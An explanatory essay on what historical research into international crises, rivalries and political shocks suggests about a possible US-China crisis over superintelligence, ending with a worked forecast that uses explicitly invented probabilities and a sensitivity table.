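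Nuclear weapons complicate the comparison further because studies disagree about whether they make war less likely. Victor Asal and Kyle Beardsley, in *Proliferation and International Crisis Behavior* (2007), found that crises were more likely to end without violence when nuclear-armed states took part, and that war became less likely as the number of such states rose. Robert Rauchhaus reported in 2009 that two nuclear powers were much less likely to go to war with each other but more likely to have smaller clashes. Mark Bell and Nicholas Miller reanalysed the question in 2015 and found no significant effect on war when both states had nuclear weapons. The disagreement is hard to settle because there are so few pairs of nuclear-armed states, and most researchers count only one war between such a pair, the fighting between India and Pakistan at Kargil in 1999.

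The first moves in a crisis can affect how it develops. In *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024) studied 300 crises between 1963 and 2019 for a project supporting US Strategic Command. They looked at the act that triggered each crisis, the other side's response and the first side's reply. In these early exchanges, restraint makes a state's promises more believable but may make it look weak, while violence makes its threats more believable and its promises less so.

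They conclude that a crisis is most likely to stay peaceful when a state avoids violence but is visibly strong, and when its adversary would face serious political consequences at home or among its allies for fighting. States were also more likely to answer restraint with restraint, and force with force, when the stakes were low. In a crisis over superintelligence, both governments would think the stakes were very high, so if Washington held back after a theft or a cyberattack, it could not count on Beijing to do the same.

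### Rivals that clash again

In *When Will They Ever Learn?* (1983), the political scientist Russell Leng followed six pairs of fairly evenly matched states through three successive crises each. Both sides usually became more coercive from one crisis to the next, and war tended to come by the third. Leng's explanation was that leaders who had lost a crisis blamed their own lack of toughness and resolved to be firmer next time, while leaders who had won saw no reason to change.

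Soviet leaders seem to have concluded from the Cuban missile crisis that they needed to be stronger in the next one, yet they signed two agreements with the United States the following year. This suggests that a government can resolve to strengthen its position for another crisis while also trying to prevent one.

Eighteen crises are a small sample, and Leng included only pairs of states that had clashed at least three times, which excluded rivals that settled matters after one or two crises. His larger dataset, *Behavioral Correlates of War, 1816-1979* (Leng, 2006), covers the actions and responses of states in 45 crises, some of which ended in war.

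Michael Colaresi and William Thompson tested the idea on a larger scale in *Hot Spots or Hot Hands?* (2002), using ICB records for most of the twentieth century. They also found that war became more likely as two states accumulated crises, and that rivalry increased the risk. Each crisis may make the next one worse, or some pairs of states may have such serious disputes that they are always likely to have crises and eventually fight. In the second case, the disputes cause the early crises, and preventing one crisis would do little to resolve them.

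The United States and China have had at least five serious crises since 1995 without fighting, so they do not fit a simple rule that three crises lead to war. Nuclear weapons, trade and the distance between the two countries may partly explain this.

Other researchers have looked for ways to keep crises from recurring. *Mediating International Crises* combined ICB data with experiments and found that crises with a mediator were more likely to end in agreement and tended to be followed by less tension in the long run. Beardsley later argued in *The Mediation Dilemma* that mediated settlements are often fragile. *Sticks and carrots for peace* disputes evidence that mediators do long-term harm when they use threats and rewards. Its reanalysis links mediation that uses them to greater stability than no mediation, although the effect fades after several years. Mediation without them makes no clear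 difference.

None of this helps much with the United States and China, because hardly any outsider could threaten or reward both of them. Shared institutions may be more relevant. *Do international organizations reduce the risk of crisis recurrence?*, which covers 1950 to 2008, argues that two states are less likely to have another crisis when they belong to more of the same organisations, whatever those organisations do. But Washington and Beijing already share many memberships, so one more would probably do little to reduce the risk of another crisis.

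### Shocks at the beginning and end of rivalries

Some events, known as political shocks, change a rivalry far more than an ordinary crisis does. In *The Initiation and Termination of Enduring Rivalries* (1995), Gary Goertz and Paul Diehl looked for shocks in the decade before each enduring rivalry began or ended. They defined an enduring rivalry as one in which two states had at least six militarised disputes over at least 20 years, and counted world wars, large transfers of territory, rapid shifts in power, civil wars and national independence as shocks. A shock preceded the great majority of both beginnings and endings.

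The result supports the idea that long rivalries rarely change course without a major shock. But shocks came before both the beginnings and the endings of rivalries, so a forecaster cannot tell from a shock alone which way relations will go. Many shocks also leave existing rivalries intact. Goertz and Diehl regarded a shock as nearly necessary for change but not sufficient.

The ten-year window is also generous. The two world wars and the decade after each take up about a third of the twentieth century. Civil wars, new states and shifts in power also count as shocks, so a large share of all years must fall within ten years of one. Many rivalries would therefore have begun or ended soon after a shock even if shocks had no effect.

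Most of the AI triggers that scenario writers imagine are much smaller than Goertz and Diehl's shocks. A stolen model or a collision at sea is closer to one of the many disputes within a rivalry. If only one country had superintelligence, that could be a shock in their sense, because it might shift power very quickly. But the rivalry could then end in accommodation or in one side's defeat, and Goertz and Diehl would count both as endings.

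### Why the record can mislead

The absence of nuclear war in past crises is fairly weak evidence that the risk was low. Suppose that two nuclear powers have had ten dangerous crises and no nuclear war. The probability of getting through all ten without war was 90% if each crisis carried a 1% chance of war, and 35% if each carried a 10% chance, so the record is about 2.6 times as likely under the lower risk. Some philosophers argue that the evidence is weaker still for a war that would kill everyone. Anyone alive to examine the record would find no such war in it, whether the risk had been high or low, so they think we can learn almost nothing from it. That argument does not apply to a limited nuclear war, which historians would survive to describe, but even there ten crises are too few to rule out a risk of several per cent.

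Famous crises are a misleading sample because people write more about the ones that changed something. In a hypothetical set of 100 crises, 20 lead to an agreement. If historians write books about 15 of those and only 8 of the other 80, readers will find that 65% of the crises in the books led to an agreement, when the true figure is 20%. The Cuban missile crisis and Chernobyl both led to agreements, so a reader who knows only these two will greatly overestimate the chance that the next crisis will too.

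States also choose which crises to start, and Beardsley and colleagues note that a state starting one has already taken its opponent's visible strength into account. An army may deter nine challengers out of ten without anyone recording a crisis. Only the tenth, who is unusually determined, appears in the data, which makes the army look like a poor deterrent. Similarly, if a communication channel for incidents quickly cleared up most misunderstandings, only the hardest cases would become crises, and researchers studying those crises might wrongly conclude that the channel didn't help.

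The word "reduction" can be misleading, because two states may go five years without another crisis for reasons unrelated to cooperation. One may have lost a war, or both may be arming or occupied with other enemies. The 2001 collision off Hainan would probably count as a crisis followed by less tension, because the next comparable dispute came much later, but China spent those years building forces that could threaten American ships near its coast. Conversely, a détente with several tense moments may do more to limit weapons than a long period without crises.

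Brecher and Wilkenfeld's outcome measures do not directly record whether adversaries signed a new agreement in the years after a crisis. One measure records how the crisis ended, for example by a treaty, a tacit understanding or a unilateral act. Another comes closer by recording changes in the "rules of the game" between states. A researcher who wanted to know how often crises produce something like the 1963 hotline would need to collect that information separately.

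Very few of the recorded crises were about a new technology. Most were about territory, governments or the treatment of minorities. *A Century of International Crisis Behavior* (Wilkenfeld, Beardsley and James, 2026) has chapters on nuclear weapons, protracted conflicts and mediation, but the only chapter with AI in its title is about using language models to code events. Nobody has a base rate for crises over superintelligence, so a forecaster who uses the general figures is assuming that such a crisis would resemble those over territory or governments.

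### A forecast with invented numbers

These problems are a reason to write assumptions down and vary them. The following numbers are invented. Suppose the United States and China have a 30% chance of a serious crisis each year. A crisis leads to détente in 25% of cases, to conflict in 10%, and to no lasting change in 65%. Once relations shift to détente or conflict, they stay there.

In any year that begins with no change so far, the chance of moving to détente is 0.30 × 0.25, or 7.5%. The chance of moving to conflict is 0.30 × 0.10, or 3%. Relations stay as they are with a probability of 89.5%, and the chance that they do so for three years running is

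0.895³ ≈ 0.72.

The other 28% divides between détente and conflict in the ratio 7.5 to 3, which gives about 20% for détente and 8% for conflict.

If 20% of crises lead to conflict, rather than 10%, the chance of conflict within three years nearly doubles, to about 16%, while the chance of détente stays at about 20%. The extra conflict comes almost entirely from crises that would otherwise have changed nothing. Two forecasters can therefore agree on the chance of détente but differ by nearly a factor of two on the chance of conflict. Assuming that 20% of crises lead to conflict is reasonable, since that is close to Rao's base rates for crises that began without violence. A forecaster who prefers 10% should have a reason, perhaps nuclear deterrence.

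The table shows what happens when one assumption changes and the others stay the same. Some rows do not add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Assumption | Détente within three years | Conflict | No change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 20% | 8% | 72% |
| 20% of crises lead to conflict | 20% | 16% | 65% |
| Chance of a crisis is 15% a year | 11% | 4% | 85% |
| Chance of a crisis is 60% a year | 36% | 14% | 49% |
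| Each repeat crisis is more dangerous | 20% | 10% | 70% |
| Détente is also possible without a crisis | 29% | 8% | 64% |

The annual chance of a crisis matters a great deal, and a writer can check it roughly against the past. The United States and China have had five serious quarrels since 1995, or about one every six years. A writer who uses a figure of 30% a year is therefore assuming that AI, or worse relations in general, will make crises almost twice as common. More crises raise the chances of both détente and conflict, so adding alarming events to a story makes both endings more likely without showing that crises reduce tension.

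The row on repeat crises is based on Leng and on Colaresi and Thompson. It adds ten percentage points to the share of crises leading to conflict each time a crisis passes without changing relations. The effect over three years is small because most of the possible histories contain at most one crisis. It would be much larger in a ten- or fifteen-year scenario.

In the last row, the two governments also have a 5% chance of reaching détente in each year without a crisis, for example through ordinary summits. About a quarter of the détentes in that row happen without any crisis beforehand.

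Détente may also be temporary. If it has a 30% chance each year of lapsing back into a race, the chance of being in détente at the end of the third year falls from 20% to about 15%. Scenario writers should therefore say whether a forecast means reaching an agreement or still having one at a certain date. By 1980, the thaw of the 1970s would count as a success under the first definition but a failure under the second.

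Dividing crises by kind also helps, because the average of 25% détente and 10% conflict might combine two very different groups. Suppose that two-thirds of crises are thefts or military clashes, which lead to détente in 15% of cases and conflict in 13%, and that one-third are AI accidents, which lead to détente in 45% and conflict in 4%. This split gives the same averages. If accidents instead made up two-thirds of crises, the three-year chance of détente would rise to 28% and that of conflict would fall to about 6%. A writer with evidence about which kind of crisis is coming, or how quickly investigators would establish its cause, can use it to adjust these estimates.

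Even with the starting figures, the most likely result after three years is that relations have not changed. About 34% of the possible histories contain no crisis, and in another 37% the race continues after at least one crisis. Scenarios seldom include a crisis that changes nothing, because it makes a poor story, but under these assumptions that outcome is more common than détente and conflict combined.
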